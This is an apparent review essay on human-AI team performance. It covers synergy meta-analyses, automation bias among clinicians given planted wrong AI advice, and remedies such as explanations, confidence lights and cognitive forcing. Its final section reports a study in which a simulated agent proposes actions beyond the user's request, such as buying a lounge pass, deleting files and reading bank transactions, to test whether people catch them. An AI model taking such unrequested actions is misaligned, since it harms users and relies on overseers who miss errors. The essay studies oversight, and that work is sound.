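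Augmentation measures the effect of giving a person an AI. A hospital that already has an AI and is deciding whether to add a doctor needs to compare the team with the AI alone, and few experiments allow that comparison. The augmentation figure draws on 451 experiments, but the synergy figure draws on only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which fifty doctors worked through written cases, some using a large language model (an AI that generates text) and some not. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. If the trial had not tested the model alone, its results would have suggested that the model had little to offer. The doctors may have benefited so little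 because they rejected the model's good answers or asked it worse questions than the researchers did.

### The same pattern with older AI

The same three researchers had found this pattern in an earlier analysis. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on non-generative AI. Augmentation was 0.64 and synergy was −0.23. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern has held across a change of technology. The difference between their synergy figures doesn't mean teams have got worse, because the confidence intervals overlap and the 2026 figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

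The average in the 2024 data combines two opposite results. Teams beat both partners when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments gave people an AI that was 73% accurate on each of several tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%, 17 points above the AI alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%, 4 points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, as AI improves, adding a person will make results worse on more tasks.

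In the 2026 data, people gained most from working with an AI that performed better than they did. This is partly arithmetic, because a weak performer has more to gain from a strong partner.

Synergy also varied by type of task. In the 2024 data, it was −0.27 for decision tasks, where people choose from fixed options, and 0.19 for creation tasks, such as writing or making images. The creation figure comes from only 34 effect sizes and is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the difference between the two task types was statistically significant. In the 2026 data, AI clearly outperformed people on decision tasks, but the two performed about equally on creation tasks. Task type may therefore matter partly because it affects which partner is stronger.

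Teams in the 2026 analysis did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. The earlier analysis found only three experiments that fixed this division in advance, and their average synergy was positive but very uncertain. In over 95% of the systems in that earlier analysis, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Its evidence is therefore mostly about taking advice, and is of little use for understanding how people monitor a machine, take over from it or direct an agent.

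### How far to trust the averages

Vaccaro and colleagues attribute about 94% of the variation in the 2026 synergy results to real differences between effects rather than chance, so a hospital can't treat −0.35 as a forecast for its own staff. The 54 experiments that tested the AI alone may also differ from the rest, for example if researchers mainly run this test when they expect the AI to perform well.

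Comparing a team with the better of its two partners, human or AI, is slightly unfair to the team. The partner who scores higher in an experiment may have done so partly by luck, and a manager has to choose between them before seeing the scores. This matters little when one partner is far ahead, but when the two are close, it could hide a small advantage of the team over either partner alone.

The links with ability, task type and division of labour may not be causal, because these features overlap. Experiments that divide the work might also use easier tasks or more experienced participants. The researchers also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. The link between division of labour and synergy (*p* = 0.031) could lose statistical significance after such a correction.

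AI agents found the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An AI from a different developer also checked 30 at each stage, and agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions based on full texts. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but with a sample of only 30, up to about 10% of all the papers could still contain such errors.

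"Performance" in these analyses includes speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, so a team can get a negative score for taking longer, even if it makes no more mistakes.

### How shared errors limit a team

Suppose a person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question, and the team has to choose between their answers. If both are wrong, no method of choosing can help. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a formula for how often this happens. Write *h* for the person's error rate, *e* for the machine's, and *ρ* for the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and rises as they fall on the same cases:

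share of cases that both get wrong = *he* + *ρ*√(*h*(1 − *h*) × *e*(1 − *e*))

If each partner errs 10% of the time, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. Both are wrong in 1% of cases when their errors are independent, but in 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. A higher correlation also leaves fewer disagreements to settle:

| Correlation | Both wrong | Partners disagree | Team error rate if it settles 80% of disagreements correctly |
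|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 7.3% |

Tossing a coin to settle each disagreement would leave the team at 10% in both rows, no better than either partner.

Guo and colleagues also derive a correlation above which no way of weighing the partners' answers and confidence can beat the better partner. In their image classification tests, combining answers raised accuracy by about 4% on average for pairs below this threshold and by almost nothing for pairs above it. But their simple formula for the threshold is exact only for partners who are barely better than guessing, so it is a poor guide for accurate systems. Their results also don't cover discussion, in which two partners might reach an answer that neither had at first.

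How much human and AI errors overlap depends on the task. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a general forecasting benchmark and 0.22 when predicting the results of social science experiments. These correlations describe the size and direction of forecasting errors, so they can't be used in the formula above. Some of the overlap is unavoidable, because when a likely event fails to happen, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

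Byun and Wilder prove that a person who is unsure how accurate an AI is is still guaranteed to benefit from it, on average, if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. When the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a more accurate AI or a less accurate person. The researchers tried to reduce the correlation by instructing the model to correct for likely human errors or to reason against the obvious answer. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task made the correlation negative. In that case the model's own forecasts became less accurate, but combining them with the human forecasts helped slightly.

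### How doctors settled disagreements

A team that chooses between a person's answer and an AI's will be wrong whenever both answers are wrong, but many teams do far worse than this limit requires. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven sets of medical diagnoses in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The table compares two of the sets, using rates calculated from the published counts.

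| | Knee scans | Bowel lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 1,548 | 10,580 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 23.7% | 23.1% |
| AI wrong | 19.8% | 27.1% |
| Both wrong | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| Final decision wrong | 22.7% | 19.8% |
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor ended up right | 16% | 77% |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor stayed right | 91% | 64% |

On the knee scans, the two partners' errors barely overlapped (the correlation was about 0.04), so a perfect choice between their answers would have left an error rate of 5.4%, but the actual rate was 22.7%. The team made 15 fewer errors than the radiologists alone and 46 more than the AI alone. On the bowel lesions, the errors overlapped much more (a correlation of about 0.36), yet the team made fewer errors than either partner alone. The doctors accepted far more of the AI's good advice than the radiologists had, though they also followed more of its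 bad advice. They corrected 245 of the 1,371 cases where both partners had been wrong, which they could not have done by only choosing between the first two answers, but they also abandoned 173 answers that both partners had got right.

Three of the seven sets showed synergy, and in all three the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate. Across those four sets, Campagner and colleagues counted 1,339 cases where clinicians wrongly kept their own answer and 169 where they wrongly switched to the AI's, which suggests that clinicians lost accuracy mostly by ignoring good advice. The researchers instead describe the pattern as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

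Having to commit to an answer first may have made participants reluctant to change it. Some designers recommend this step to stop people anchoring on the AI's answer, so it may replace one bias with another. The AI was also simulated in all four sets, while the tool for bowel lesions was real.

The paper proves that if people change an answer only when the partners disagree, synergy requires each partner to correct the other more often than mislead them. Applied to the person, this requirement is the break-even condition from the team error formula.

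Software, rather than a person, can settle disagreements between doctors and AI. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) combined the diagnoses of doctors and language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than individual doctors, single models, and groups made up only of doctors or only of models. Doctors and models evidently contribute different knowledge, even if a doctor who receives AI advice often fails to benefit from that difference. However, written cases are simpler than real patients, and somebody would still have to act on the combined diagnosis.

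### Whether people could learn to use AI better

The typical experiment gives people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice. They learned the correct answers in only 10 of the papers.

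Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Synergy was then 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This may help explain why the 2024 analysis found no overall benefit from explanations. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people need to find out that some of those answers were wrong before they can learn which explanations to distrust.

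The evidence is thin, though. The 0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so something else about those studies could account for the difference. Berger and colleagues also analyzed decision-by-decision data from three studies and found that people learned to follow a better AI when they had useful signals to learn from. Following a better AI brings the team closer to the AI's level, but to exceed that level, people also have to learn where the AI is weak.

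Feedback is harder to provide at work than in an experiment. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was cancer. A bank that rejects a loan applicant may never find out whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Whether a useful team has to beat both partners

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that synergy, which they call complementarity, is too narrow a test of a good team. A team can perform badly and still pass if each partner alone does worse. A person who always accepts the answers of an AI that never errs forms a reliable team with it, but that team fails the test because it can't outperform the AI alone. Results can also improve overall while getting worse for a particular group of patients.

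The synergy test also leaves out cost. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting the cost of the interaction from the gain in accuracy, using an exchange rate that each institution must choose and justify. If human review takes six minutes per case and lowers the number of errors in 1,000 cases from 50 to 40, the institution spends 10 hours of staff time for each error it prevents. That would be worthwhile for missed cancers but excessive for misfiled invoices. Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make synergy a legal requirement, because organisations would then try to maximise a single relative score.

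This is a good argument against using synergy as the only test, but a weaker defence of teams that do worse than the AI alone. Anyone who keeps a person in such a team should be able to name a benefit that makes up for the extra errors. For example, Vaccaro and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a person in radiology or bail decisions might reduce rare but disastrous errors, even while making more small ones.

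### What each view can claim

Where the AI is better than the person, these experiments suggest that adding a human reviewer makes decisions less accurate, so they can't be cited as proof that a reviewer generally improves accuracy. People who want a human in charge can still argue from accountability, which the experiments don't measure. They can also argue that a person may use information the AI lacks or stop a system that is failing. A participant who judges 30 images in an online study has little opportunity to do either.

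The large differences between experiments support the designers' belief that the arrangement matters. The doctors in the two medical datasets had almost the same error rate at first, but only one group later beat the AI. But designers can't yet say which feature of a system produces synergy, because most of the evidence comes from comparing studies that differ in many ways. Averages also don't show whether people notice a particular wrong answer. Researchers test this more directly by giving people misleading advice.

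Safety engineers who study whole organisations can fairly object that the experiments leave out most of the organisation. According to Berger and colleagues, all 370 effect sizes in the 2024 analysis came from laboratory or online settings where people had only one task. The results may therefore overstate how well human-AI teams perform on a busy ward, or understate how well they perform when experienced staff have used the same tool for years. For the same reason, the experiments provide no evidence that better staffing or incentives would turn a performance loss into a gain.

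The evidence most strongly supports having people make fewer decisions, at least on tasks where the AI is clearly better and a person would only second-guess it. But it doesn't justify removing people in general, which would have raised the error rate from 10% to 27% in the bird task and from about 20% to 27% for the bowel lesions. An organisation has to test its own staff, its AI and the two together to know which kind of task it has.

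To assess risk, we still need to measure how much harm an AI causes alone and how much it causes with a person, on the same real cases. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls for something similar in medicine, a comparison of people, AI and people with AI that includes the effect on outcomes where relevant. Ordinary experiments are too small to measure this for the worst errors. If 100 people make 30 decisions each, a disastrous error that occurs once in 10,000 decisions has about a three in four chance of never appearing in the study. An employer that uses a system daily could collect enough cases by recording the AI's answer, the operator's final decision, what happened afterwards and how serious each error was.

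## Can operators tell when the machine is wrong?

To test whether people notice wrong answers, researchers choose cases whose outcome they already know, then show people advice that is right on some and misleading on others. Mike Rayo, Dane Morey and colleagues at Ohio State University did this with a tool that warns nurses of a patient's decline. Their study came out in the journal npj Digital Medicine in June 2025 and is one of the largest experiments of its kind, according to Ohio State's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). About 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care and rated, from 1 to 10, how concerned they were about the patient. The researchers describe the four displays they compared in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025):

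- No AI assistance.
- A percentage, the AI's prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention.
- The patient's vital signs with AI annotations that highlighted the relevant data.
- Both the percentage and the annotations.

The nurses' judgement was 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the predictions made no significant difference.

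A fall of more than 100% is possible because the study measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose nurses without AI give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 3, a gap of 4 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 6.4 points. A 100% fall closes it, so the ratings no longer help identify who is in danger. After a 120% fall the gap is −0.8, so the nurses are, on average, more worried about the safe patients than about the emergencies. A ward that sent its next free doctor to the patient with the highest rating would then tend to choose someone who was not in danger.

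The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses without AI handled easily, so the nurses and the algorithm could in principle have made up for each other's weaknesses. But when nurses saw a misleading prediction on one of these easy cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that the nurses could not reliably tell which predictions were wrong, and that neither laziness nor a conscious decision to defer to the AI explains the result.

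An average would hide most of the harm from the AI's worst predictions. If nine predictions in ten were as good as the best in the study and one in ten was as bad as the worst, the nurses' judgement would still improve by about 43% on average. A hospital that looked only at that figure would buy the tool without learning that it could reverse a nurse's judgement. The researchers therefore test people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, a method they call Joint Activity Testing.

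The study is limited because nearly all its participants were students and, unlike nurses on a ward, they couldn't go and look at the patient. It also doesn't show how often tools in use make predictions as misleading as the worst ones it tested. But bad predictions can be common without anyone on the ward realising it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how well a model performs across a population.

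### Radiologists and mammograms

An earlier experiment found a similar effect among specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists score 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting scores, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

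The table gives the results and the ratio of the catch rate *c* to the false-override rate *f*. *c* is the share of wrong suggestions that ended in a right score, and *f* is the share of right suggestions that ended in a wrong score.

| Radiologists | Right score when the AI was right | Right score when the AI was wrong | *c*/*f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.3 |
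| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 2.6 |

The inexperienced radiologists changed right suggestions to wrong scores at about the same rate as they changed wrong suggestions to right scores. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the 40 test images, they would have finished with about 38% of scores wrong. The very experienced group would have finished with about 29% wrong, barely better than accepting every suggestion. These figures may understate how many errors the radiologists noticed, because someone who rejected a wrong suggestion could still have replaced it with another wrong score.

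In this experiment, accuracy was 80% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice. People often summarise this as wrong advice cutting accuracy from 80% to 20%, but part of the gap is the help that correct suggestions gave, because nobody scored the images without advice. The researchers also used a far higher error rate than real systems have, and no patient depended on the scores. The very experienced group had only five radiologists, so the benefit of experience is also uncertain. The nurse study's researchers argue that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

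A later study used a real commercial AI and did include unaided readings. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues published it in Radiology in July 2026, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes it. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI marked suspicious areas but failed to mark 14 of the cancers. The readers' median sensitivity for those 14 (the share they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

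False marks misled readers much less than missing marks did. On the 14 healthy cases where the AI marked something, the readers' specificity, the share they correctly left alone, rose from 21% to 39%. It is unclear why the false marks helped. In one example, two of the marks had suspicion scores of 35% and a third had a score of 10%, so readers may have taken a low score as reassurance. Being misled by a missing mark is an error of omission, the same kind of error that grounded the Royal Majesty.

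The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers looked at fewer points per second (0.44 against 0.47) and for less time at each. These differences are only about 4% to 6%, so less searching seems unlikely to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Readers may have looked at some of the tumours and decided that they were harmless because the AI had not marked them.

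Chen and colleagues suggest that developers should set their systems to miss fewer cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. But they advise against increasing the number of marks, because marks take time to check. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more, a difference that would add up in a screening programme that reads thousands of images a week. Lowering the threshold for a mark catches more cancers but also adds marks, so meeting both aims probably requires a more accurate AI. The study was small, and its readers always worked without AI first.

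People may be as bad at resisting wrong advice from other people as from machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. If so, a warning that "AI can make mistakes" addresses only part of the problem.

### Doctors with advice from language models

A language model can produce a fluent argument for any diagnosis, which might make its mistakes harder to spot than a wrong number on a scale. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the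 model's advice unchanged, while for the other half the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

Doctors given unchanged AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large, or 23 to 28 points, if the advice on the other three had the same effect in both groups. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unchanged advice and 76.1% in the group with planted errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

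*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. In that study, correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect support pushed accuracy significantly below what people achieved without help.

Counting every agreement with a wrong AI as blind trust can exaggerate the AI's influence, because doctors would have made some of the same mistakes without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first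 diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

The remaining 17 points may reflect real over-reliance, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The doctors without it also could not look anything up, although they could in a real clinic.

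### Evidence from real clinics

Experiments with planted errors show that wrong advice can mislead people, but it may have less opportunity to do so in a clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Before their appointment, some patients talked to a chatbot that asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report for about 15 seconds before seeing the patient.

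The researchers then looked for signs that specialists had copied the chatbot's assessments. They tried to classify the specialists' notes by whether the patient had used the chatbot, and did little better than chance. They also compared the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment, and found no significant differences. Given these results, the 28.7% reduction in consultation time with the chatbot did not seem to come from specialists adopting its conclusions without thinking.

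This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show much about whether the specialists could spot a wrong report. The researchers planted no errors. The reports and the specialists' notes openly disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, and many notes were blank. If a specialist followed a bad suggestion once a week, the overall pattern of their notes would hardly change. The hospitals also showed the report on the patient's phone so that specialists couldn't paste it into the record. That precaution may have protected their judgement, and a hospital that puts AI text directly into the patient's file might see more copying.

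Breast screening offers stronger evidence that AI can help despite automation bias. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other. Slightly fewer cancers surfaced between screening rounds in the AI-supported group (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), although that difference could be due to chance. The rate should have been higher with AI support if radiologists had overlooked many more tumours because the AI had not flagged them.

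The MASAI result is compatible with the 39% sensitivity in Chen's experiment. Readers can be bad at finding the cancers an AI misses and still find more cancers in total, as long as the AI misses few. But the harm then falls on the women whose tumours the AI overlooks.

### Explanations

The pooled experiments in the previous section found no overall benefit from explanations, which are meant to help people catch errors by letting them check the machine's reasoning. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, that suggest why. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A radiologist can check a box around a suspicious patch on a scan by looking at the patch, but checking three paragraphs in favour of a rare diagnosis may take as much medical reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez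 hypothesises that this is why AI has helped more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis.

The form of the explanation also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI. The gains of 5.0 points for the single diagnosis and 2.5 points for the list could be due to chance.

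Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify the AI's mistakes. Their data support this when the alternative is a ranked list of diagnoses. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in about 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, but in 63% to 80% of cases when that diagnosis was at the top of a list. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, which discourages doctors from considering others.

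The data don't show that radiologists catch more of the AI's errors when they see its reasoning than when they see only its answer. Those shown a single diagnosis accepted wrong ones 25% to 31% of the time, about as often as those shown the reasoning. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, so that group had better advice to follow. In an analysis of only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. The rates for wrong advice are based on few cases, since GPT-4 misdiagnosed only four to seven of the 20 in each format. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

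### Confidence displays

A display that shows how likely each of the machine's answers is to be right could direct the operator's attention to the doubtful ones. Dratsch recommended such a display for mammography in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), along with teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of a display like this. Seventy-two doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors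 who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is a useful gain, perhaps half the size of the drop in performance that the planted errors caused among the doctors in Pakistan, although the two trials used different models and cases. The researchers produced the rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families, rather than taking it from ChatGPT itself, so the coloured light gave the doctors a second opinion. If all the models shared a misconception, the light would be green next to a wrong answer. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure.

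Showing operators the machine's confidence may help less. In an experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, some participants saw a message such as "The AI is 60% confident in its suggestion" when the AI was uncertain. They did no better than participants who saw only the suggestion and an explanation. A confidence score helps only if it tends to be lower when the answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that language models' stated confidence is high whether or not their medical answers are accurate.

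### Deciding before seeing the advice

The meal experiment mainly tested cognitive forcing, which is deliberate friction that makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. The forcing designs made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient.

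| | No AI | AI suggestion with explanation | AI suggestion with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected. But people who had never seen the AI's suggestions did much better on the same questions, so forcing reversed less than half of the harm from showing people wrong suggestions. It made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that forcing reduced people's accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right. Forcing therefore raised *c*, but it seems to have raised *f* as well. Everyone would have picked more of the right ingredients by accepting every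 suggestion.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence here that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. Deciding first may also make advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. The radiologists in the previous section who committed to a reading of a knee scan and then ignored good advice fit this pattern.

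Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The designs failed particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work, who presumably need them most.

Cognitive forcing may work better when people have to answer a specific question. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who used AI for writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reading the draft, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, a second had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

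Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Asking both questions may not have helped, and may even have done harm. Users thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by surveying its users would probably pick the less effective one. The finding is relevant to AI agents, which often present a plan for approval before they start work, but it comes from writing tasks, where a bad draft does little harm and the user can fix it.

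Of the remedies so far, the traffic light has the best evidence of improving decisions overall. Forcing mostly replaces missed errors with needless overrides, so it suits only tasks where a missed error does far more harm than a needless override.

### Training

All 44 doctors in the trial in Pakistan had taken the 20-hour course in AI. The trial therefore shows that trained doctors still follow some wrong advice, but not whether the training helped, since untrained doctors might have followed more of it. To measure the effect of the course, researchers would have to assign some doctors to it at random and then show everyone the same planted errors.

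The content of the training probably matters too. A course can teach doctors that language models invent facts without giving them any practice at catching invented facts. Liu and colleagues propose that medical students work through cases with an AI's list of diagnoses, some plausible but inconsistent with how the body works, and explain what is wrong with each flawed diagnosis. This resembles the planted errors in baggage screening, except that the student has to give a reason. The proposal has not been tested in a trial. It would train people to find errors of commission, but the readers in Chen's study also needed practice at finding tumours that the AI had not marked.

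### How often models guess

A machine can make an operator's job much easier by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Leading models differ widely in how often they do this. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures it with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm counts the share it answered wrongly rather than declined. In late 2026 this share was 59% for one leading model and 4% for another.

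Suppose two models each fail to answer 200 of an operator's questions correctly. The first gives wrong answers to 59% of them, or 118, and declines the other 82. The second gives wrong answers to 4%, or 8, and declines the other 192. If the operator catches 30% of the wrong answers, they miss about 83 from the first model and about 6 from the second. To miss only about 6 from the first model, the operator would have to catch about 95% of its wrong answers, far more than anyone managed in the experiments above.

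A model with a low rate is not the better choice for every job. The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a model that answers more questions correctly could guess more often on the rest and still give fewer wrong answers in total. The operator of the second model also has 192 questions left to research, and may go back to the first model because it always seems to have an answer. Results on factual questions are also a limited guide to performance in diagnosis or programming, where a model may be unable to detect its own mistakes.

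To decline to answer, a machine also needs a way to show doubt. A chatbot can reply that it doesn't know. The mammography tool in Chen's study gave a suspicion score for each area it marked, but it marked only areas that scored at least 10 out of 100. Readers therefore couldn't distinguish, from its output, healthy tissue that scored 0 from a tumour that scored 9.

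## Does an operator's supervision hold up with repeated use?

The experiments on misleading advice mostly tested people once, on a few dozen cases. Someone who supervises an AI agent may answer that many requests in a morning, and do so every working day. Their attention may fade within hours. Over months they may stop reading the requests, and over years they may lose the skill to recognise a mistake.

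### A single session

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated AI agent through a day of errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the errands required. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet and reading recent bank transactions.

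One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model picked out as needing a decision, including all seven excess ones. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approving every action | AI model filters first | Rules written in advance |
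|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions approved, out of those shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Excess actions that went ahead, out of all of them | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excess actions than the group that reviewed each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). This is surprising, because people can write rules calmly, and fatigue doesn't affect a rule once it is written. But these advantages apply only when a rule allows or blocks an action without asking the user, and participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 245 excess actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to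 the participants, who approved 133 of them.

Choosing "ask" must have seemed prudent, because participants were writing rules for a day they hadn't seen, and a "never" rule for spending would have stopped the agent from booking the ride to the airport. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked only excess actions, but just 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

People who had written rules approved two-thirds of the excess actions they saw, while people without rules approved two-fifths, and the reason for this is less clear. The strictest people may have written "never" rules, which would have removed their refusals from the count. That can't explain the whole gap, because the group's approval rate would still have been 54% if its members had refused every excess action that their rules handled. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the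 danger, but the experiment can't show this. Yan also added 19 people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the gap was slightly larger without them.

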